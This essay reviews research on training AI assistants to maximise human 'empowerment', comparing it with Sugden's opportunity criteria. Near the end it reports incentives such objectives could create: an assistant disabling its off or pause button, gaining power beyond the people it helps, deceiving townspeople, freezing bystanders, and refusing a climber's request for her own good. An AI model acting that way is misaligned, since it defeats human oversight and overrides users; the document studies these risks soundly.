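*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

The first term, *H*(*S*), is the entropy of the resulting state, or how uncertain an observer is about that state before learning what the person did. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows her actions. The difference, called mutual information, is how much the observer learns about the state from her actions. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

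If actions always have the same effect, an observer who knows the actions has no uncertainty left, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when the person is equally likely to end up in any state she can reach. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states she can reach. A woman who can get to four different rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a robot opens four doors to new rooms, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If one of those doors instead leads to a room she could already enter, she can reach seven rooms and has about 2.8 bits. In this simple case, empowerment ranks situations just as Pattanaik and Xu's rule of counting options does.

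The two measures differ when there is noise. Suppose the woman's wheelchair is faulty and the four rooms lie in a circle. When she steers for a room, she is equally likely to end up there or in the next room around the circle. If she is equally likely to steer for each room, she is equally likely to end up in each, so *H*(*S*) is 2 bits. An observer who knows where she steered still can't tell which of two rooms she reached, so *H*(*S* | *A*) is 1 bit. Her empowerment is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit, the same as if she could reach only two rooms but always got to the one she chose. If a robot repaired the wheelchair, her empowerment would double to 2 bits, even though she could reach no more rooms than before.

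Du and colleagues turned this measure into a training method called Assistance via Empowerment. The assistant's reward is a weighted estimate of the person's empowerment, plus terms for any general requirements, such as avoiding collisions. They first tested it on a simulated person trapped by four heavy blocks in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where she wanted to go.

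When the assistant tried to infer the person's goal from two candidates that included the right one, she always reached it, in an average of 2.6 steps. She reached it in 55 per cent of trials when neither candidate was right, and in 50 per cent when every space on the grid was a candidate. The assistant sometimes pushed a block onto her goal, and her waiting beside it gave the assistant no new information. With empowerment as its reward, the assistant freed her every time, but she needed 4.8 steps on average. Goal inference was therefore faster when the designers had a short, correct list of goals, but much less reliable when they didn't.

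They also tried the approach with 20 people who played a difficult video game that involved landing a spacecraft with help from an automated co-pilot. Calculating empowerment was too slow for this, so they approximated it by how widely the craft's position varied after random sequences of actions. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the empowering co-pilot and 17 per cent with an otherwise similar one. Participants rated their own control at an average of 4.7 out of 7 with the empowering co-pilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of survey questions. When empowerment was weighted too heavily, the co-pilot kept the craft hovering and prevented it from landing.

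### Control that people actually use

Channel capacity depends on what a person could do if she chose her actions in the most informative way. A cook with forty spices has high channel capacity even if she only ever uses salt. Myers and colleagues instead measure "effective empowerment", a person's influence when she and the assistant behave as they actually do. They calculate the mutual information between her current action and the state of the world at a random later time. They then add this up over every moment of the interaction, giving later moments less weight.

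Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because it requires only records of what people did, but it is further from Sugden's idea of opportunity. When a café adds soup to its menu, this is a gain under the Individual Opportunity Criterion even for a customer who never orders soup, but her effective empowerment stays the same. If she always orders the same sandwich, her effective empowerment at the counter is zero however long the menu is, because an observer learns nothing from seeing her order.

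Myers and colleagues estimate the quantity by training a program to recognise which later state followed a given situation. The program sees a situation, the state that really came later, and a batch of states that followed other situations. It learns to give the real one a higher score. One score takes the person's action into account and another leaves it out. The difference between them is, apart from a constant that does not matter for training, an estimate of

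log [ probability of the later state given her action / probability of the later state without knowing her action ]

Suppose the probability that a pot of soup will be ready in ten minutes is 0.6 if the cook adds an onion now, and 0.3 on average over everything she might do. If she adds the onion and the soup is ready in time, the ratio of these probabilities is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit. The assistant receives values like this as its reward, so it learns to give the cook's actions more influence.

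On the grid with two blocks, this method did as well in the end as Assistance via Empowerment. With five, seven or ten blocks it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's role. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

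| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Assistance via Empowerment | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. The comparison with reward inference is not very impressive, because that method barely beat a random assistant in one kitchen and did worse than one in the other two. The version tested may have been a poor example of reward inference.

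Myers and colleagues also prove that high effective empowerment guarantees a person a minimum average reward under three assumptions: she can eventually reach every state, she is more likely to take actions that serve her goal, and her possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The third assumption implies that a cook is as likely to want the onion on the floor as in the soup. The guarantee also covers only the average over goals, so a person with a particular goal may still get less than the minimum.

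### Finishing only the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text by predicting the next token (a word or part of one). It focused on coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often suggest a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. She accepts it and spends the next few minutes fixing it.

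Their method, called Empower, trains the assistant to write what the programmer would almost certainly have written anyway and to stop when she has a real decision to make. It prepares each training example as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Give a language model the text before the cut, and have it calculate the probability of each token that actually comes next.
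3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, to get the cumulative likelihood of the continuation.
4. Keep the longest continuation whose cumulative likelihood is above a chosen minimum.
5. Train the assistant to produce that continuation when it sees the text before the cut.

Suppose a programmer has typed "for price in", the minimum is 0.8, and the next four tokens in the finished program are these:

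| Next token | Probability | Cumulative likelihood | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| prices | 0.99 | 0.99 | yes |
| : | 0.98 | 0.97 | yes |
| new line | 0.95 | 0.92 | yes |
| if | 0.40 | 0.37 | no |

The assistant learns to finish the line and stop. The programmer then decides whether to add up all the prices, pick out some of them with an "if", or do something else.

The rule does not require anyone to rate suggestions or state a goal. Ellis and colleagues did not even show the model that calculated the probabilities which problem the program was meant to solve. The connection with empowerment is that a person's next token cannot reveal more about the future text than there was uncertainty about the token to begin with:

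*I*(next token; future text) ≤ *H*(next token)

If the next token is nearly certain, writing it gives the programmer almost no influence, so she loses little by leaving it to the assistant. A token that is hard to predict may also give her little influence, because the inequality sets only an upper limit on it. For example, a variable name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. Because the rule uses cumulative likelihood, it also cuts off long passages in which every token is nearly certain. With a minimum of 0.8, it stops after 22 tokens if each has a probability of 0.99.

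Another limitation is that probability measures what programmers usually do. If 97 per cent of them would sort a list from smallest to largest, the rule treats the order as settled, although the other 3 per cent would choose differently. They can reject the suggestion, as an employee can opt out of a default pension plan, but they have to notice it first.

### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 554 competitive programming problems, with a large language model simulating the programmer. In each round, the assistant made a suggestion, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and then wrote up to ten tokens. A problem counted as solved only if the finished program passed every test. The researchers compared Empower with untrained assistants and assistants that had learned to write a fixed number of tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

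| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Trained to write 20 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.1 |

Empower had the highest success rate in every row, on average roughly double that of the assistants trained to write 20 tokens. The abstract of the 2025 version reports an average increase of 192 per cent, which is close to the largest gap in the table (28.2 against 9.7) but much more than the average. With the Llama programmer, Empower's 21.8 per cent was only slightly above the 19.8 per cent of an untrained Qwen 8B that could suggest at most ten tokens, and the difference could be chance.

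The Llama programmer accepted untrained assistants' ten-token suggestions more often than Empower's, but solved fewer problems with them. A designer who used acceptance as a measure of what the programmer wanted would have picked a less useful assistant.

The method needs only examples of text that people have written, but in these experiments a language model wrote all the training programs, one for each of 4,138 problems, and Ellis and colleagues did not check whether the programs worked. So the simulations show that the rule helps one language model work with another. The researchers also ran a user study to get evidence about people.

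### Eighteen people and two assistants

Each of the 18 participants worked on one of two short Python problems, one of which was to simulate a player crossing a grid with lava on some squares. They spent 25 minutes on it without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant had been trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

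Fourteen of the 18 participants (78 per cent) said they would most enjoy using the Empower assistant in practice (*p* = 0.015). If people had no preference, a result at least this favourable to Empower would occur about 1.5 per cent of the time, or about 3 per cent counting equally lopsided results the other way. A smaller majority, 61 per cent, found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance.

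| | Empower | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The acceptance rate was 31 per cent higher with Empower, but both rates were low. Because Empower also made fewer suggestions, people accepted about 17 each, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. Ellis and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.0002 for the difference in rates. This probably overstates the certainty, because it is roughly the value obtained by treating almost 10,000 suggestions from only 18 people as independent. Some of the reduction in deleted text is also unsurprising, since Empower's suggestions were about half as long.

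The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* in 2026. That version's abstract still includes the main results of the user study (the 78 per cent, the *p*-value of 0.015 and the 31 per cent), but no longer includes the 192 per cent increase or the finding that Empower made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. No independent replication of the user study seems to have appeared yet.

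The participants probably preferred the Empower assistant, but the study does not show why. They may have liked that it stopped at decisions, or just that its suggestions were shorter and less frequent. Comparing it with an assistant trained to be equally brief, but to stop at random points, would help to separate these explanations.

The cutoff that Ellis and colleagues chose for the user study makes the first explanation harder to defend. In the simulations shown for Gemma, they set the minimum cumulative likelihood at about 0.8, but they lowered it to about 0.06 for the user study because people in a pilot tended to prefer that setting. With the lower minimum, the suggestion in the example would include the "if". A suggestion could include three choices as uncertain as a coin toss before the rule cut it off. Participants therefore preferred an assistant that stopped sooner than the alternative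 but still made some decisions for them.

### Advice, money and health

Ellis and colleagues expect the method to be useful for writing, for navigating applications, and for assistants that take predictable actions on a user's behalf, but they acknowledge that they tested it only on competitive programming problems. Mistakes in that setting are easy to catch and undo, because the programmer can see each suggestion before she accepts it, delete it afterwards, and run tests to check whether the program works.

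On a medical form, however, an answer that is easy to predict for most patients can be very important for one of them. If 95 per cent of patients write "none" when a clinic asks about allergies, an assistant with a minimum of 0.8 would learn to fill that in. A patient who is allergic to penicillin and accepts the suggestion without reading it may not discover the mistake until she takes the drug.

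Advice raises a more basic difficulty, because the rule trains an assistant to write what its user would probably have written herself, and people ask for advice when they don't know the answer. Suppose a woman wants to take £5,000 out of a savings account to buy a car. An assistant could save her time by filling in her name and account number on the withdrawal form and leaving the amount blank. But she may most need to know that the bank charges £400 for early withdrawals and that the charge ends next month. She couldn't have written that herself, so the rule doesn't train the assistant to tell her, even though telling her would give her more control over her money than filling in the form would.

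The participants also had a fixed goal, passing the tests, and 25 minutes to think about it before they used either assistant, so their preferences between programs had little chance to change. The study therefore can't show how such an assistant would work for people whose wants shift, like Joe at the canteen counter or Clare with her £20.

Fifteen minutes of use also cannot show whether an assistant that people enjoy is bad for them in the long run. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use AI assistants in practice and finds a meaningful potential for disempowerment. It warns that developers who optimise for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment, and it recommends interviewing users and following them over several sessions. A programmer who lets an assistant finish all her routine code might gain time for design or forget how to write the routine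 parts. Asking her after 15 minutes which assistant she enjoyed would not show which of these would happen.

A newer proposal starts from the goals people might have. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that channel capacity does not reflect whether people can attain goals or the limits of their reasoning, and does not combine the power of several people. For example, if a tenant has the legal right to challenge a rent increase but is unable to follow the procedure, channel capacity would still include the challenge among the things she could bring about.

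Heitzig and Potham instead measure people's power to achieve a wide variety of possible goals, and can account for limited rationality and social norms. They do not assume that an AI system can learn what a particular person currently wants, because goals change and observers cannot reliably identify them. By their measure, an assistant could give the tenant more power by explaining the procedure for challenging the rent increase, whether or not she has decided to use it.

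## Should an AI assistant aim at options instead of wants?

Empowerment and Sugden's criteria are both attractive partly because they let someone try to help a person without first working out what she prefers. But the two ideas have separate origins. Klyubin and his colleagues took empowerment from information theory, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* adds ideas from welfare theory and from Amartya Sen's work on people's capabilities. These researchers do not present their methods as applications of Sugden's theory, so any comparison with it is an interpretation.

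| | Sugden's criteria | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Citizens who want advice about their institutions | Developers who need a goal for training an assistant |
| What counts as an option | Anything a person is free to choose | Any state of the world that her actions make more likely |
| Size of the set | Not measured: a set ranks higher only if it contains the other | Measured in bits |
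| Other people's options | Count, through the exchanges that groups can make | Don't count unless the developer adds them |

The difference in audience is the easiest to resolve. An adviser to citizens could recommend an empowering assistant to a user, just as they could recommend a larger pension, because it may be useful whatever she turns out to want.

Measuring the size of the option set makes more difference. Suppose an assistant can keep a woman's seat on the train to her sister's town, or give it up and hold seats to three other towns. She can also stay at home, so she has two options (1 bit of empowerment) in the first case and four (2 bits) in the second. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would give up the seat, and if she often visits her sister, she would have a good reason to object. The Individual Opportunity Criterion gives no reason to give up the seat, because neither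 set of options contains the other.

Empowerment also counts outcomes that nobody would offer anyone as an option. If a woman's actions determine whether her windows are open, closed or smashed, the possibility of smashed windows adds as much to her empowerment as the possibility of open or closed ones. By contrast, in Sugden's model of a market, a person's options are only the combinations of goods that she could get by trading.

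### People the assistant does not serve

An assistant can widen one person's options by narrowing someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular times, which makes it harder for her team to organise its own work. The assistant's training gave no weight to the team's flexibility, so it obstructs the team even though nobody designed it to.

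Yang and colleagues call people in the team's position bystanders. They measure a bystander's loss by comparing two assistants in the same surroundings:

loss = bystander's empowerment with an assistant that acts at random − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

They use effective empowerment, added up over the whole interaction. They also prove that the bystander must lose empowerment overall if the assistant makes harmful moves often enough. Suppose a trained assistant makes ten more harmful moves than a random one, each harmful move reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, and everything else the assistant does adds at most 1 bit. The bystander then loses at least 1 bit overall.

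Yang and colleagues simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids to find out how often this happens. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal square and received a new goal on reaching it. Walls and boxes stood in their way, and the assistant could move the boxes. Some assistants were trained to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. The team generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

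| What the assistant could do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are much too large for that. When the assistant had more power over its surroundings, it did less damage to bystanders by aiming at the user's options than by aiming at her goal.

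Bystanders lost control in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander shut in a corner because the user never had a goal there. The goal-inferring assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest these assistants treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed the bystander would move at random, so freezing her brought less benefit. If they are right, part of empowerment's advantage comes from how they estimated it.

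These percentages are not estimates for offices or homes. The program that generated the layouts boxed the user in at the start, which gave the assistant a reason to rearrange the grid. The baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random and might free a trapped bystander by luck. The simulated bystanders also never adapted, whereas a real team would probably complain about the meeting rooms.

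### Sharing a meeting room

One remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts in which people also needed a key to reach their goals. An assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. Training on the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

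The user's empowerment resembles individual opportunity, because increasing it can reduce somebody else's options. Adding the bystander's empowerment does not turn it into interactive opportunity. Suppose an office has one meeting room, free at 10:00 and 11:00, and the manager and her colleague Priya each need it for at most an hour. If the manager's assistant books both times, the manager can use the room at 10:00, at 11:00 or not at all, so she has three options and Priya has one. Together they have log₂ 3 + log₂ 1 ≈ 1.6 bits of empowerment. If each has one booking, each can use it or not, and together they have 2 bits. An assistant trained to maximize the sum would therefore share the room.

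The Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion requires that the manager and Priya be free to make any exchange they might both want. The assistant could hold both bookings and still pass if it accepted Priya's offer to take the minutes in return for one. It could fail even after sharing the bookings equally if it ignored her request to swap 11:00 for 10:00. The criterion also requires a prior rule about who is entitled to the room, and the office may not have one.

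Nobody could make such offers on the grids, where a bystander had no way to ask the assistant to move a box or to give the user anything in return. Yang and colleagues report that assistants took control from bystanders even when they could have made moves that helped both people. These losses are harder to defend than Tom's loss when apples became more expensive, because Tom's apples went to people willing to pay more for them.

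### Adding up the power of several people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective for an assistant that affects many people. The assistant estimates a person's chance of attaining each goal she might have, giving less weight to goals that take longer, and combines the results into a measure of her power:

individual power = log₂ [sum over possible goals of (chance of attaining the goal)^ζ]

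They set ζ above 1, usually at 2, to favour reliable options. If a person can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2, so she has 1 bit of power. If she can choose only between two coin tosses with four different outcomes, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so she has no power by this measure.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the 2026 paper by the same two researchers, derives a similar objective from axioms. It combines individuals' power as follows:

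group power = −log₂ [sum over people of 2^(−ξ × individual power)]

long-term power = −log₂ of the expected value of [sum over future times of γ^delay × 2^(−η × group power)]^ρ

The parameter ξ controls how strongly the assistant favours people with little power. A γ below 1 gives later times less weight, while η and ρ discourage power that is uneven over time or uncertain. With ρ = 1, this formula ranks futures as the 2025 version does if both use the same figures for individual power.

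The assistant maximises this quantity "softly", meaning it takes better actions more often than worse ones but doesn't always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham expect any formula to miss some important aspect of power, and think that relentless maximisation could do great damage to whatever the formula missed.

The group formula's treatment of inequality is easiest to see when ξ = 1 and everyone can attain their goals with certainty. The sum inside the formula is then the total of 1/n over all people, where n is the number of goals a person can attain, and a lower sum is better. If Ana and Ben have four attainable goals each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If the assistant takes one from Ana and gives Ben three more, the sum falls to 1/3 + 1/7 ≈ 0.48, which counts as an improvement.

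Now suppose Ana and Ben have two options each, and the assistant could leave Ana with only one. The sum would rise from 1 to more than 1 however many options Ben gained, so no gain to Ben alone could justify taking away Ana's last real choice. But if Carla also started with two options, and she and Ben both gained thousands, the sum for the three of them would fall from 1.5 to just over 1. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to 1,000 others who start with two options each would require a ξ of about 10.

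This is how a social planner reasons. Heitzig and Potham take several of their axioms from welfare economics, including a rule that favours transfers from the powerful to the less powerful. An assistant that followed their formula would have a reason to take away Ana's option. But an adviser who had to justify this to Ana could tell her only that Ben gained more. Sugden's measure of interactive opportunity can also miss an individual's loss, as it did with Tom, but it doesn't involve weighing Ana's options against Ben's.

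### What such an assistant would do

Both papers allow for people's mistakes. In the 2025 paper, the assistant assumes that a person sometimes acts from habit and otherwise tends, though not reliably, to choose actions that serve her goal. It also assumes that she prepares for the worst that the assistant's promises still allow. This gives the assistant a reason to make promises, for example by labelling its buttons. The 2026 paper can use any model of how people with a given goal behave.

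One consequence is that the assistant may offer a shorter menu. If a person's accuracy in choosing is β, and each of *k* options leads to a different goal, her power is greatest when

*k* ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

Suppose β = 3, so a diner choosing between two dishes gets the one she wants 95 per cent of the time. With ζ = 2, the assistant would offer her about 19 dishes. She would get the one she wants only 53 per cent of the time, but in the formula the wider range outweighs the lost accuracy. With ζ = 5, it would offer about five, and she would get the one she wants 83 per cent of the time. This treats choice overload more plausibly than counting options does, but someone has to decide how much weight to give accuracy. Under the Individual Opportunity Criterion, cutting dishes from the menu is never in her interest.

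*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also implies that the assistant should check some orders before obeying them. If one order in ten is a mistake and waiting does little harm, the assistant should ask for confirmation once and then obey.

There is little evidence that an assistant can learn from this objective. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained one in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the assistant fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. The simulation included only one person, so it did not test how the formula trades one person's power against another's. The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper.

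Heitzig and Potham list several incentives that people may not like. The assistant might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would normally leave a pause button working, but might disable that button too if it expected people to press it often or to lose a lot while the assistant was paused.

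An assistant that aims at options might also deceive people about each other. Suppose half the residents of a town save water in a drought, but only because they believe nearly everyone does. If the assistant told them the truth, they might stop, and the town could run short. If a good water supply lets residents attain more goals, the formula gives the assistant a reason to keep them misinformed. Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the assistant predicts.

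They add that such effects occur only when they increase total power, so it is unclear whether the effects are undesirable. A contractarian can object more clearly that an adviser cannot recommend this deception to the residents, because it stops working once they know about it.

### Getting the job done

People often ask an assistant to get something done. A woman who asks for a ticket on the 9:00 train to Leeds does not want a longer list of trains. This objection is strongest against an assistant that gives all her possible goals equal weight, because buying the ticket uses money she could have spent on many other things. Du and colleagues' co-pilot had a similar fault, since it kept the spacecraft hovering when the researchers weighted empowerment too heavily.

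*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* offers two replies. An assistant that never obeyed would deprive the woman of the power to get a ticket by asking, so even a purely empowering assistant has a reason to obey eventually. A developer could also let the assistant learn which goals are likely and give those more weight. If it learned quickly from her request, it would behave almost like an ordinary assistant, while slower learning would keep more of her other options open.

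Sugden's theory suggests that options may be a better standard for the rules under which assistants operate than for every action an assistant takes. He uses opportunity to judge markets, and does not expect a shopkeeper to maximise each customer's opportunities. When a thirsty man asks for a cold drink, the shopkeeper sells him one. An assistant could likewise buy a ticket that a user asks for, provided that the user can cancel it on reasonable terms, ask for something else tomorrow, or move to another assistant.

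### Restrictions and dangerous options

Some users ask for fewer options. Suppose a man tells his assistant on Monday to block betting sites until Sunday, then tells it on Friday to unblock them. An assistant that maximised his range of future actions would have little reason to block the sites at all. One that always followed his latest request would unblock them on Friday, making the block useless. A developer can treat the offer of a block as an extra option, just as a savings account that restricts withdrawals is an extra option for savers. The man could agree on Monday that the assistant will lift the block only 24 hours after he asks. But the assistant would still have to refuse him for a day, and maximising his options on Friday gives it no reason to do so.

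Other options are dangerous. Heitzig and Potham think their assistant would give people the means to harm themselves only if it predicted that they very probably wouldn't, because a serious injury would reduce their power later. It would be even more reluctant to help people harm others, because of the weight it gives to those with little power.

Aiming at options deals with the worst cases, but it makes the assistant something of a guardian. Suppose a woman wants to learn to climb without ropes and accepts the risk. The assistant might refuse to teach her because a fall could take away many of her future options. It would then be overruling her for her own good, even though it measured her good by options instead of by health or happiness. When a request endangers other people, citizens can agree on a rule against helping with it, and the assistant does not need to judge what is good for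 the user.

### An assistant that changes what people want

Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, strengthen or narrow. For example, a shopping assistant might persuade its user over several months to like the brands that are easiest to deliver. It would then satisfy more of her wants than before, and her purchases would look like evidence that it was serving her well.

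Heitzig and Potham's objective counts every possible goal equally, whichever goal a person actually has, so an assistant can't raise its score merely by persuading her to want something easier. This advantage of an options view may disappear in the version that learns which goals are likely, since the assistant could then influence the weights its own formula gives to those goals.

Effective empowerment is less reliable as a safeguard. If the assistant persuades a shopper to buy the same brand every week, her choices become predictable and her effective empowerment falls. But it falls in the same way if she finds a favorite brand on her own, and it may not fall if the assistant replaces one varied set of habits with another.

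Wants shaped by an assistant are also a problem for Sugden's idea of the responsible person, who treats her choices as her own even when the position of a can on a shelf influenced them. Unlike a shelf, which is the same for every customer, an assistant can learn what persuades one user and adjust its approach for months. Sugden could reply that the user is still autonomous if she feels in control, as people who adopt their neighbours' tastes usually do. That reply is weaker here because a skilful persuader can leave her feeling in control. If a company designed the assistant to change her tastes for its own profit, it is odd to hold her alone responsible for the purchases that follow.

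Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, calls the general problem a "manipulation externality". It occurs when one party's actions change how another person forms her preferences, the change affects what she would choose, and no price, compensation or system of rights accounts for it. The definition excludes changes that come from her own learning or from public information. Perrier argues that such manipulation can undermine the second welfare theorem because it alters the preferences economists use to judge the outcome.

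Sugden's market theorem does not rely on preferences, so manipulation does not invalidate it. But his test gives no grounds for objecting to manipulation, just as it gives none for objecting to a nudge. A rule against such manipulation would need another justification. Citizens could agree to such a rule without deciding which tastes are good. For instance, they could require assistants to disclose when a seller has paid for a recommendation.

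### Norms for the job of an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different aim for a general-purpose assistant, which is to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than satisfy its user's preferences as fully as possible. The paper leaves the full list of standards for society to decide, but suggests some. If a user were torn between two jobs, a good assistant would help her understand them without claiming to know which was better. It would not assume that she wants the same things in different settings. It would let her values change without manipulating them. If she wanted to hurt someone in anger, it might try to dissuade her, and it would refuse to do direct harm itself.

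Empowerment is on this list, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Du and colleagues, say that an assistant should empower people to make informed choices. But it is only one of several duties. The others give an assistant reasons to buy the train ticket without delay and to refuse to help with violence, and those reasons are difficult to derive from a measure of options.

They argue that developers already train chatbots partly in this way. The people who compare answers usually judge whether each one is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than just saying which they would enjoy. Their judgements are evidence of how well an answer meets a standard, so a developer doesn't need to find a single ranking behind everything a user does.

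Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate its standards. Suppose most users say they would enjoy an assistant that writes copyrighted stories. A developer who added up preferences would build it, but people could agree to give copyright holders a veto. Staff who share a meeting room could similarly agree that no assistant may hold more than one booking for the same meeting. That rule would protect Priya without anyone having to measure her empowerment in bits.

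Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach "contractualist" in a broad sense that includes contractarianism, and it has much in common with Sugden's. They reject adding up everyone's preferences, want arrangements that benefit all parties, and use the Austrian economists' argument that a central planner could never gather enough information. They prefer negotiated norms to a single system that serves humanity as a whole, partly because they do not expect AI developers to be impartially benevolent.

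They differ from Sugden over what counts as agreement. When real negotiation would be too slow or costly, they would let an AI system follow norms people would hypothetically accept. They also lean towards requiring reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. Sugden objects to hypothetical contracts like Rawls's because real people may have good reasons to refuse the terms. His objection seems at least as strong when a company that sells assistants works out what its customers would have agreed to.

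They also say that a user's values can take priority over her immediate requests. Suppose a woman who cares about her health asks for a cake recipe. An assistant that applied this principle too eagerly might give her one for fruit salad instead. Hausman made the same inference when he took Joe's regrets to show that Joe really preferred fruit, and Joe's reply that small pleasures matter to him too would apply equally well here.

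In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that attempts to correct preferences depend on outside judgements, such as what counts as full information, which the preferences themselves cannot supply. Infante and colleagues raise a similar objection to purification, but Edelman and colleagues respond by asking for richer models of value, which would separate lasting values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions. Sugden, by contrast, wants a thirsty man's taste for a cold drink to count just as it is, so an assistant would need the man's permission to discount it as a mere taste.

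A user can give that permission, for example by telling her assistant to remind her of her health goals when she asks for recipes, and to stop if she finds the reminders annoying. An adviser who followed Sugden could recommend this arrangement to her, and it would also satisfy much of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want from a good assistant. The standards are harder to describe as agreed if a developer writes them and she only clicks "accept", or if nobody asks the coworkers who have to be in meetings with her assistant.
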